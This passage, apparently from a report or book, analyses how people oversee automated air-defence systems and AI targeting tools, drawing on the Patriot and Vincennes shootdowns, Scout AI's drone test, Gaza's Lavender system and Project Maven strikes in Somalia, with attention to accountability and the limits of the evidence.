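*Who is controlling whom?*, an article on AI in security decisions, suggests having AI supervise people rather than the reverse. It argues that a person who supervises AI may become a "moral scapegoat" for its mistakes, whereas a decision made by a person under AI supervision stays more closely tied to somebody who can be morally responsible for it. An AI checker that reviews an officer's decision fits this arrangement, but the officer's control depends on what the checker can do. A checker that raises an objection and shows a photograph of the ambulances leaves the officer with a real decision and better grounds for making it. A checker that can block an approval takes away some of the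 officer's control, though usually the effect is that nobody is killed. The worst design for accountability would remove every option except approval and still record the officer as the person who decided.

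## The record of automated air defence and AI-directed drones

The experiments on AI advice put no lives at risk. Air-defence crews, however, have supervised automated weapons in combat for decades, and military inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail. Two American systems have especially well-documented histories. The Army's Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles, and the Navy's Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and weapons. Both followed rules that engineers had written, rather than patterns learned from data. But their crews had much the same job as an officer supervising an AI system today. They had to understand what the computer showed, notice when it was wrong and act in time.

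### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were under attack. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the error partly to the computer's classification criteria. These covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

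The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could look at the symbol on their display and use identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. No reply came, probably because the Tornado's IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the full picture of aircraft in the area.

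The crew's IFF check was only partly independent of the computer's classification, because the computer also treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. A single fault in the Tornado therefore led both the computer and the crew to misidentify the aircraft. The inquiry board concluded that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the jet as friendly, even without a working IFF.

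The automation bias that Talbert sees in the Patriot crews only loosely explains the Tornado shootdown. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but even a thoroughly sceptical crew would have found little on its screen to support its doubts. Its best option was to wait, which is hard for people who think a missile is about to hit them. The jet's flight path was about to change, and the computer would probably then have reclassified it.

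### The American F/A-18

Eleven days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then commanders had added a safeguard. Hawley (2017) worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he explains that units left their computers in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, but kept their launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, which was supposed to give commanders a second look.

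When a ballistic missile appeared on the display, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant. The first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the ballistic missile was a false track caused by radar interference. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

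US Central Command published a different version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

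The two accounts disagree about whether anybody meant to fire, and neither gives the time available for the decision. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because it turned an ordinary order to prepare into an order to shoot. In Central Command's version, the crews made the same error and treated agreement as confirmation. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the batteries used the same type of equipment and the command centre had heard from one of them before labelling the track.

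### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot crews shot down two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the crews' 11 engagements. Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. If a computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An AI checker has the same problem when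 genuine targets far outnumber civilian sites, but its false alarms flag genuine targets as civilian, whereas a false alarm in air defence can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack but had been a poor match for Iraq. It recommended more human oversight and control. Hawley agrees that people could not keep up with a mass attack if they had to control every launch. He says the mismatch arose because engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is far more traffic and much of it is hard to classify. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

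Hawley is less confident that more oversight would work. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then taking over in an emergency. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. After 2003 the Army added more checks and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But crews still made similar mistakes in tests of later software, particularly when something unexpected happened.

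### The Vincennes

In the Patriot cases, the crews accepted a computer's mistake. Aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes on 3 July 1988, the computer recorded an aircraft's height correctly, but the crew got it wrong. The ship shot down the aircraft, Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing on a scheduled route to Dubai, and killed some 290 people.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs two errors. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor picked up a military IFF signal and announced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport. The sailor had selected the airliner on the display, but the IFF equipment didn't follow it automatically and kept monitoring the area near the runway for almost 90 seconds.

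Then, when the airliner was about 15 miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed throughout the flight and had reached about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The sailor's screen would have shown the climb, as would that of the officer who advised the captain on air threats, but the officer passed on the reports without checking the screen. Three other crew members supported the claim of a descent, though investigators couldn't establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

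The airliner was in the air for only seven minutes. Captain William Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before deciding to fire, and had less than a minute for the final decision. Meanwhile his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown equipment around. The large displays in front of him couldn't show altitude. Navy doctors who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect.

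Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. The officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still unidentified, heading for the ship and not answering warnings. Aegis could show that the aircraft was climbing but couldn't identify it as an airliner.

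The computer may also have been partly at fault. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, reports that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The crew correctly answered that 4474 was descending, but the system had by then given that number to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, and the airliner's number was now 4131. On this account, the captain received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The 1988 investigation, however, had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

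Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides saw that the aircraft was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had better information. He was like a checker who has good, independent evidence but stays silent out of deference to the system under review.

A general instruction to trust the computer less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have been bad advice on the Vincennes. An automatic checker would have had mixed results too. On the Vincennes, a simple rule could have compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar altitude and flagged the contradiction, which might have given Rogers a reason to hesitate. In the Tornado's case, a similar checker using the battery's own data would have found no IFF reply and flagged nothing, so that crew needed information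 from outside the battery.

### Who answered for the shootdowns

US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command reached a similar decision about the F/A-18. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who failed to abort the engagement after launch. He considers the recommendation hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he didn't hold them responsible.

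The British board listed the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the training among the causes of the Tornado's loss. People had chosen all three, but the board's published summary assigns no blame to those people. Hawley had also warned the Army in a 1992 paper about the dangers of running Patriot in automatic mode, and a specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

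After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist nevertheless sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, a mild measure, for failing to check the information. Crowe argued that the officer wasn't culpable and that publicity had defeated the purpose of a normally private letter, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn. Rogers later received a military decoration, the Legion of Merit.

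The investigation mostly judged Rogers on what he knew in those last few minutes. Cox adds that the Navy at first kept part of the background from the public. Rogers had taken the Vincennes into Iranian waters, contrary to standing orders, chasing gunboats that weren't attacking neutral ships. Some other officers thought he had brought the emergency on himself. Someone with four minutes and bad information may decide reasonably and still have to answer for how the situation arose.

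The Navy responded more harshly to a more recent case. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of IFF and data-link failures beforehand, and says the ship's crew believed both systems were working. A summary on a US Department of Defense website also cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the ship didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough. Task & Purpose reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, though Marine Corps Times doesn't say whether the shootdown was the reason. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had himself failed to assess the accumulated risk.

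The moral crumple zone argument predicts that the last person to act takes the blame. The Gettysburg case may fit it. In the three older cases, reviewers mostly excused the last person to act, and nobody who had chosen the criteria, the training or the mission received a formal penalty. For the victims' families, the result looked much like a responsibility gap, even though people had made all the relevant choices.

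### Scout AI's demonstration

Patriot and Aegis crews had a display to watch and a chance to intervene. In 2026 the American startup Scout AI demonstrated an AI supervisor that left people with less to do. According to TechSpot, citing Wired, someone entered a command phrase into the company's Fury Orchestrator software at a closed military test in California. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and assigned parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones. The vehicle drove to its assigned point and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck.

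The command phrase is the only human action TechSpot describes during the mission. The software gave the clearance to detonate. Beforehand, people had picked the truck and the test area, retrained commercial-style models for military tasks, and set the rules of engagement under which, the company says, the system operates. A person was arguably in the loop if the command phrase identified that particular truck, but the software made the selection if the phrase described only a type of target or an area to search. TechSpot does not give the wording or report whether someone could have called off the drone.

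Delegation adds another problem because each smaller model was an agent that issued its own commands to the machine carrying it, so a person's instruction was interpreted several times before any explosion. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, a single order between two military posts led to a launch that the person giving it didn't intend. A log of what each model received and passed on would help investigators find such a misunderstanding afterwards. Preventing one would require a pause before the attack so that a person could see how the system had interpreted the order.

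One successful test shows that the sequence can work, but gives very little evidence of how often it fails. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 successes in a row. Even that many tests would probably not reveal an error as rare as the Patriot shootdowns, which occurred once in 20,000 flights. The target was also easy in one respect, because nobody had to work out whether the truck was civilian.

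Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says the system has an advantage over older weapons that follow fixed scripts because it can adapt. That ability also makes it harder to test, because testers can't list in advance everything it might do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the aircraft-identification experiment with cadets, told Wired that the United States needs such technology to stay competitive but will find it hard to verify that the models are reliable and secure. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for deployment.

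### Choosing targets for Ukraine's drones

Ukraine uses drones that guide themselves for part of an attack. Philip Breedlove, a retired American general and former NATO commander, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine's sea drones are rarely autonomous. He said that with the more sophisticated ones, a person picks the target and tells the drone to lock on, and the drone then attacks by itself, using evasive manoeuvres set in advance.

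Breedlove's reason for keeping people involved, which he gave for Western forces in general, is that machines can have better sensors than people and still miss what matters. His example is a bus full of schoolchildren about to pass the target. Having a person choose the target beforehand doesn't fully solve this problem, because the bus may arrive after the drone has locked on. Somebody has to keep watching and be able to call off the attack, or the drone has to recognise the bus.

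The arrangement is easier to justify at sea than in a town. A warship in open water will probably remain a military target, and there may be few civilians nearby. In a town, a drone that had locked on to the supposed radio workshop would still attack it even if the building had since become a clinic with patients inside.

Breedlove also says that no weapon is truly autonomous, because people always train it, launch it and decide where and what it may attack. By that standard, Scout AI's drone wasn't autonomous either. The definition is a useful reminder that people remain involved somewhere, but it hardly distinguishes a commander who picked out one ship from an engineer who trained a model a year earlier. Breedlove is also an outsider to Ukraine, whose crews and developers can better explain how often their drones lose contact or lock on to the wrong thing. Their practice may have changed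 since he spoke.

### One supervisor over many drones

Scout AI is also competing for a US defence contract to control several drones as a swarm, and Breedlove says both the United States and China are working on drones that operate together. Swarms are appealing partly because one person could direct many machines. The number one person can direct depends on how often the drones need a decision and how long each decision takes.

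Suppose each drone asks its human supervisor for a decision once every ten minutes on average, and each decision takes 45 seconds. Twenty drones would create 90 seconds of work every minute, which is impossible. Ten would create 45 seconds of work a minute, which sounds manageable, but requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together. If s is the time per decision and u the share of the supervisor's time in use, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait, W, before the supervisor turns to a request:

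W = u × s / (2 × (1 − u))

With ten drones, u is 0.75 and the average wait is about 68 seconds, longer than the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. Halving the number of drones to five lowers u to 0.375 and cuts the average wait by four-fifths, to about 14 seconds. Real waits in an attack would probably be longer, because drones flying to the same place tend to need decisions at the same time.

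The supervisor's control then depends largely on what a drone does while it waits for an answer. If it holds off until a person answers, the supervisor keeps control but may lose the target. If it goes ahead unless a person objects, the supervisor is in much the same position as a crew with Patriot in automatic mode, and when the queue is long, drones may act on requests that nobody has reviewed. A unit could combine the two, for example by letting drones change course without asking but requiring approval before any attack.

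An AI supervisor could shorten the queue by handling routine requests and passing on only the difficult ones. The person would then depend on its summaries, much as Rogers depended on one officer for the air picture while he dealt with gunboats, a helicopter and two other American ships. Software wouldn't panic or shout, as the sailor on the Vincennes reportedly did, but it could still present a mistake as certain. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended showing on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that the captain wouldn't have to rely on anyone's report. The equivalent for a drone supervisor would be showing the latest camera picture next to the AI's description of the target.

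### Inquiries, demonstrations and interviews

The inquiries are the best available evidence of why people and machines failed together. The Vincennes investigators could compare testimony with tapes that recorded the aircraft's path second by second and every button the crew pressed. But armed forces usually investigate only disasters, so inquiries can't show how often crews catch a computer's error in time. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, but they are anecdotal. Investigators also often belong to the organisation at fault. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary of the F/A-18 case, and the summary didn't explain how the crews had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

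A company demonstration has the opposite bias, because the company chooses the task and has a strong incentive to publicise a success. The demonstration is good evidence that a capability exists, but an army deciding whether to rely on that capability would also need results from failed runs and from tests in which the right decision was to call off the attack.

Interviews can cover routine practice that never reaches an inquiry, such as whether crews ignore a rule when they are busy. They are less reliable about what happened in a particular attack. Several people on the Vincennes sincerely remembered an aircraft diving towards them, and investigators could correct them only because the ship had kept its data. A drone that explodes on its target may destroy its own record. Unless it has already transmitted its sensor data and the instructions it received, an inquiry may have to rely solely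 on the memory of someone who was supervising nine other drones at the time.

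## Reports on AI-advised targeting in Gaza and Somalia

Journalists and casualty monitors seldom have evidence like the tapes and testimony that investigators used to reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown. Much of the evidence about AI advisers in Gaza comes from insiders, who usually speak to journalists anonymously. An insider can describe how a unit really used its software but may not know whether other units worked the same way. The evidence for Somalia comes mainly from counts of strikes and deaths. Casualty monitors can use local news, photographs and witnesses to show that people died in a particular place on a particular day, but their records rarely show why somebody chose the target.

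### What Gospel and Lavender reportedly do

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza. It relied on official statements, press reports, interviews and material the military had put online, some of it apparently by mistake. Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. According to press reports, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures whose destruction is meant to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Lavender scores residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which someone can become a target. Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people already marked and alerts operators when one of these people enters a particular place, often the family home.

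Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender uses a method called positive unlabelled learning. The software starts with people the military already suspects, finds traits they share, and looks for those traits in everyone else. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, suggests that these traits could include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians under bombardment also change phones or addresses repeatedly. The method's mistakes are hard to count because the training data contain no confirmed civilians to test it on. If the military was wrong about some of the original suspects, the software would look for more people like them.

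The fourth tool used phone locations to estimate how many people had left each of 620 areas of Gaza. Officers told journalists that these estimates influenced which weapons they could use where. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found population figures matching ten-year-old census data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. It couldn't confirm what the military used the figures for, but a harm estimate based on them would have the same problem as the workshop's three-year-old file.

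### The claims of Israeli intelligence officers

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war in Gaza. They said that in the war's first weeks the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets. Officers could adopt its lists without having to check why it had marked someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly used the lists this way knowing that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

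If one in ten of the 37,000 people Lavender marked was a mistake, about 3,700 were on the list wrongly. The army didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this isn't an estimate of deaths. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate, and the army then approved extensive use of the system. Random sampling is a sound way to estimate an error rate, but the result depends on what the unit compared the predictions with. If it used the same intelligence as Lavender, it would have counted some shared errors as correct. The figure also applies only to the threshold in use at the time, since a lower one would add people with weaker evidence against them and probably a larger share of civilians.

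A check that the target is male can't distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. The check was also brief. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, quotes an Israeli intelligence source who described spending 20 seconds on each target, doing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human". Even 60 approvals at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, this officer could have spent much longer on each target. The lack of any requirement to look further may therefore explain the brief checks better than a lack of time does.

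Where's Daddy? adds another source of error, because a phone may have a new owner and its location may be imprecise. Suppose the identification is right 90% of the time, the location is right 80% of the time, and the two errors are independent. Only 72% of strikes would then hit a militant at home. Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked at night, when whole families were home, so the other 28% of strikes could still kill many people.

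### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military disputed much of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition and any further Israeli restrictions. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each target. The military rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

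Part of the disagreement may come from a difference between rules and practice. A directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But Abraham's sources also said that nobody required a thorough check in the early weeks, which directly contradicts the statement.

The Israeli military's denial that it uses any AI system to look for militants is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. The presentation described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The military may mean that the software only supplies scores and people identify the militants. Lavender would then be an AI adviser in the ordinary sense, and how much the people added would depend on what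 they checked.

The officers' testimony has weaknesses too. Six people are a small sample, and if they worked in the same few units, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent accounts would be. Officers who regret a strike may also find it easier to say the machine made the decision. But their admission that they approved targets in 20 seconds is more believable because it reflects badly on them. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, concludes that the evidence suggests the military favoured speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems. In March 2026 Airwars repeated the figures of 37,000 targets and 20 seconds, and noted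 that Israel had never officially accepted killing civilians in AI-assisted strikes.

### Project Maven since 2017

The Pentagon first worked with Google on Project Maven. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. Inside Story, reviewing a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, notes that Maven's founders mainly wanted better targeting to save soldiers' lives and apparently gave little attention to civilian casualties.

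The project's computer vision, software that finds objects in images and video, reached battlefields earlier than outsiders knew. In March 2026 Airwars still dated its first major deployment to the war in Ukraine in 2022. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, dates its arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

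Manson reports that the project's first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Airwars gives a similar figure for deserts where the weather changes the landscape. These figures don't show how accurate the current software is, and they don't separate missed objects from false detections. A model that misses 70% of vehicles is of limited use, but one whose detections are wrong 70% of the time could lead analysts to investigate dozens of harmless objects. Judging the models fairly would also require knowing how accurate human analysts are on the same footage.

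The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines the results with other intelligence in a single display. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. After the campaign in Iran began, the number rose to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), though many of these users probably never select a target. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it an established place in Pentagon budgets. The contract ceiling is now above $1 billion.

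Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency in charge of Maven's computer vision, said in 2025 that Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He said a team of 20 using Maven and the Smart System had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to dismiss a duplicate detection, but it leaves very little time to find out whether a building has become a clinic.

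### Two strikes and the missing record of AI use

Shabibi describes a case in which Maven may have worked as intended and still contributed to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most sensors were pointed at the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm labourer, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he was on his way home from an olive press with two friends when helicopters fired on them. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

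If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside. A second detection model would have confirmed the vehicle without catching that mistake. Someone still had to identify the passengers, and a fast detection may have left less time to do it.

The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, shows how little a military may record about its use of AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that month that machine learning had helped identify targets for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent his family a letter of condolence.

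When Airwars asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because a lack of records can't show that AI played no part. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they don't examine the technology used to select targets. An officer, supplier or commander can hardly be held accountable for an AI adviser's mistake if nobody recorded that the adviser was involved.

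### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Without such records, Shabibi compared whole periods, the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and the two years after. The analysis used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, which go back to 2007. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a blog's summary of the version published by The Intercept. The last row is calculated from those figures.

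| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes corresponds to about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so correspond to the higher number of deaths per strike.

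The increase per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The shares differ by about six percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. A few incidents can also change the death count substantially. A raid by US and Somali troops at Bariire in August 2017 reportedly killed ten civilians. If Airwars counted the raid among the 64 strikes, it accounts for about 40% of the deaths in the earlier period.

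### The looser strike rules of 2017

At the end of March 2017, more than eight months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to the New York Times' *Trump Eases Combat Rules in Somalia Intended to Protect Civilians* (2017), proposed strikes had until then generally needed vetting by several agencies, the target had to threaten Americans, and there had to be near certainty that no civilian bystanders would die. Under the new rules, commanders could attack people simply for being fighters of the militant group al-Shabaab, without outside vetting, and could accept some civilian deaths if they judged them necessary and proportionate.

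The timing of the strikes fits the rule change much better than it fits Maven. The rate roughly tripled after the rules changed and, apart from January and February 2019, stayed level after Maven arrived. US forces carried out 14 strikes in 2016, or 1.2 a month, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Amnesty International's *USA/Somalia* counts 34 in the last nine months of 2017, or 3.8 a month, nearly all of them before Maven could have had much effect. There were 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year, or 3.9 a month. The total rose to 63 in 2019, but 24 of those came in January and February, and the rest of the year again averaged 3.9 a month. These counts are lower than Airwars' because they leave out many alleged strikes and ground raids.

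It is less clear that the new rules made each strike more dangerous. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command, said he would keep the near-certainty standard even though he no longer had to (Serle, Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2017). But Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who commanded special operations in Africa until June 2017, said in Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) that men of military age became legitimate targets if they were with known al-Shabaab members in areas the military considered sympathetic to the group. Africa Command replied that this did not accurately reflect its standards.

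Amnesty investigated five incidents in one region, in which 14 civilians died, ten of them between October and early December 2017, under the new rules but before or just as Maven arrived. The sample is too small and selective to give a rate, but it shows that serious mistakes were happening without Maven. On 12 November 2017, a strike killed three farmers camped beside a road near the village of Darusalaam. They had been irrigating their land late into the night, as farmers there often do because they depend on flooding from the river. This may have looked suspicious from the air. An AI checker that applied the staff's ideas about suspicious behaviour would probably have classed it as suspicious too, but somebody who knew how local farmers work might have objected.

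### Other changes in the war and in the records

Some of the escalation had begun under President Obama, whose administration allowed more strikes in 2016 by interpreting self-defence broadly. In October 2017 an al-Shabaab truck bomb killed more than 350 people in Mogadishu. Ten of the 29 US strikes that Serle had counted by mid-November came after the bombing. The Intercept's 2026 article also points to approvals by officers lower in the chain of command and greater use of private contractors. Famine may have made identification harder, since groups of people, often armed, were moving in search of food and water.

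Many deaths may go unreported because al-Shabaab bans smartphones with cameras or internet access in its territory and punishes people it suspects of spying. Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia by February 2020, when Airwars put the number since 2007 at between 71 and 139. Undercounting would distort the comparison if monitors missed a different share of deaths in each period. A change in who collects the data can change that share, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, as Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains.

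Strikes are also hard to attribute. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) argues that Airwars includes strikes on such weak evidence of US involvement that comparisons between periods become unreliable. Airwars' director, Emily Tripp, replied that broad criteria help capture underreported incidents, which the US military can then be asked to clarify. The criticism applies mainly to 2023, when Turkish drones had made responsibility harder to establish, so it matters less for 2015 to 2019.

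### Whether Maven reduced or increased civilian harm

The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the order of events accurately, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the deaths. Airwars' site gives a more careful conclusion about AI, that the analysis "finds no evidence that it reduced harm". The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that establishing AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

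The lack of evidence that Maven reduced deaths also doesn't show that it failed to reduce them. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.65, the observed 0.52 would mean that Maven had prevented a fifth of the deaths. If the rules alone would have raised the figure only to 0.45, the observed 0.52 would suggest that Maven had made strikes deadlier. The data are consistent with either possibility, and with such inaccurate early software having made no difference at all.

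A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The record from Somalia does not support that claim, and those who make it ought to supply the evidence. They would need to count total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike. If an AI adviser reduced expected civilian deaths per strike by 20% but doubled the number of strikes, total expected civilian deaths would still rise by 60%.

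A better study would compare strikes made with and without AI in the same months, under the same rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, researchers would need about 680 strikes of each kind, roughly six times as many as Airwars recorded in Somalia over the four years. They would also need to know which strikes used AI. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that label into the target folder and the strike record, the military could at least tell a family like al-Rawi's whether AI had helped choose the target.

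## The strike on the Minab school

In Somalia, monitors could count deaths but seldom learn how targets were chosen. Much more has come out about the US strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury. The case closely resembles the workshop example, because the military had not updated its main record of the building after its use changed. However, most of what the public knows about the targeting comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

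### From naval base to school

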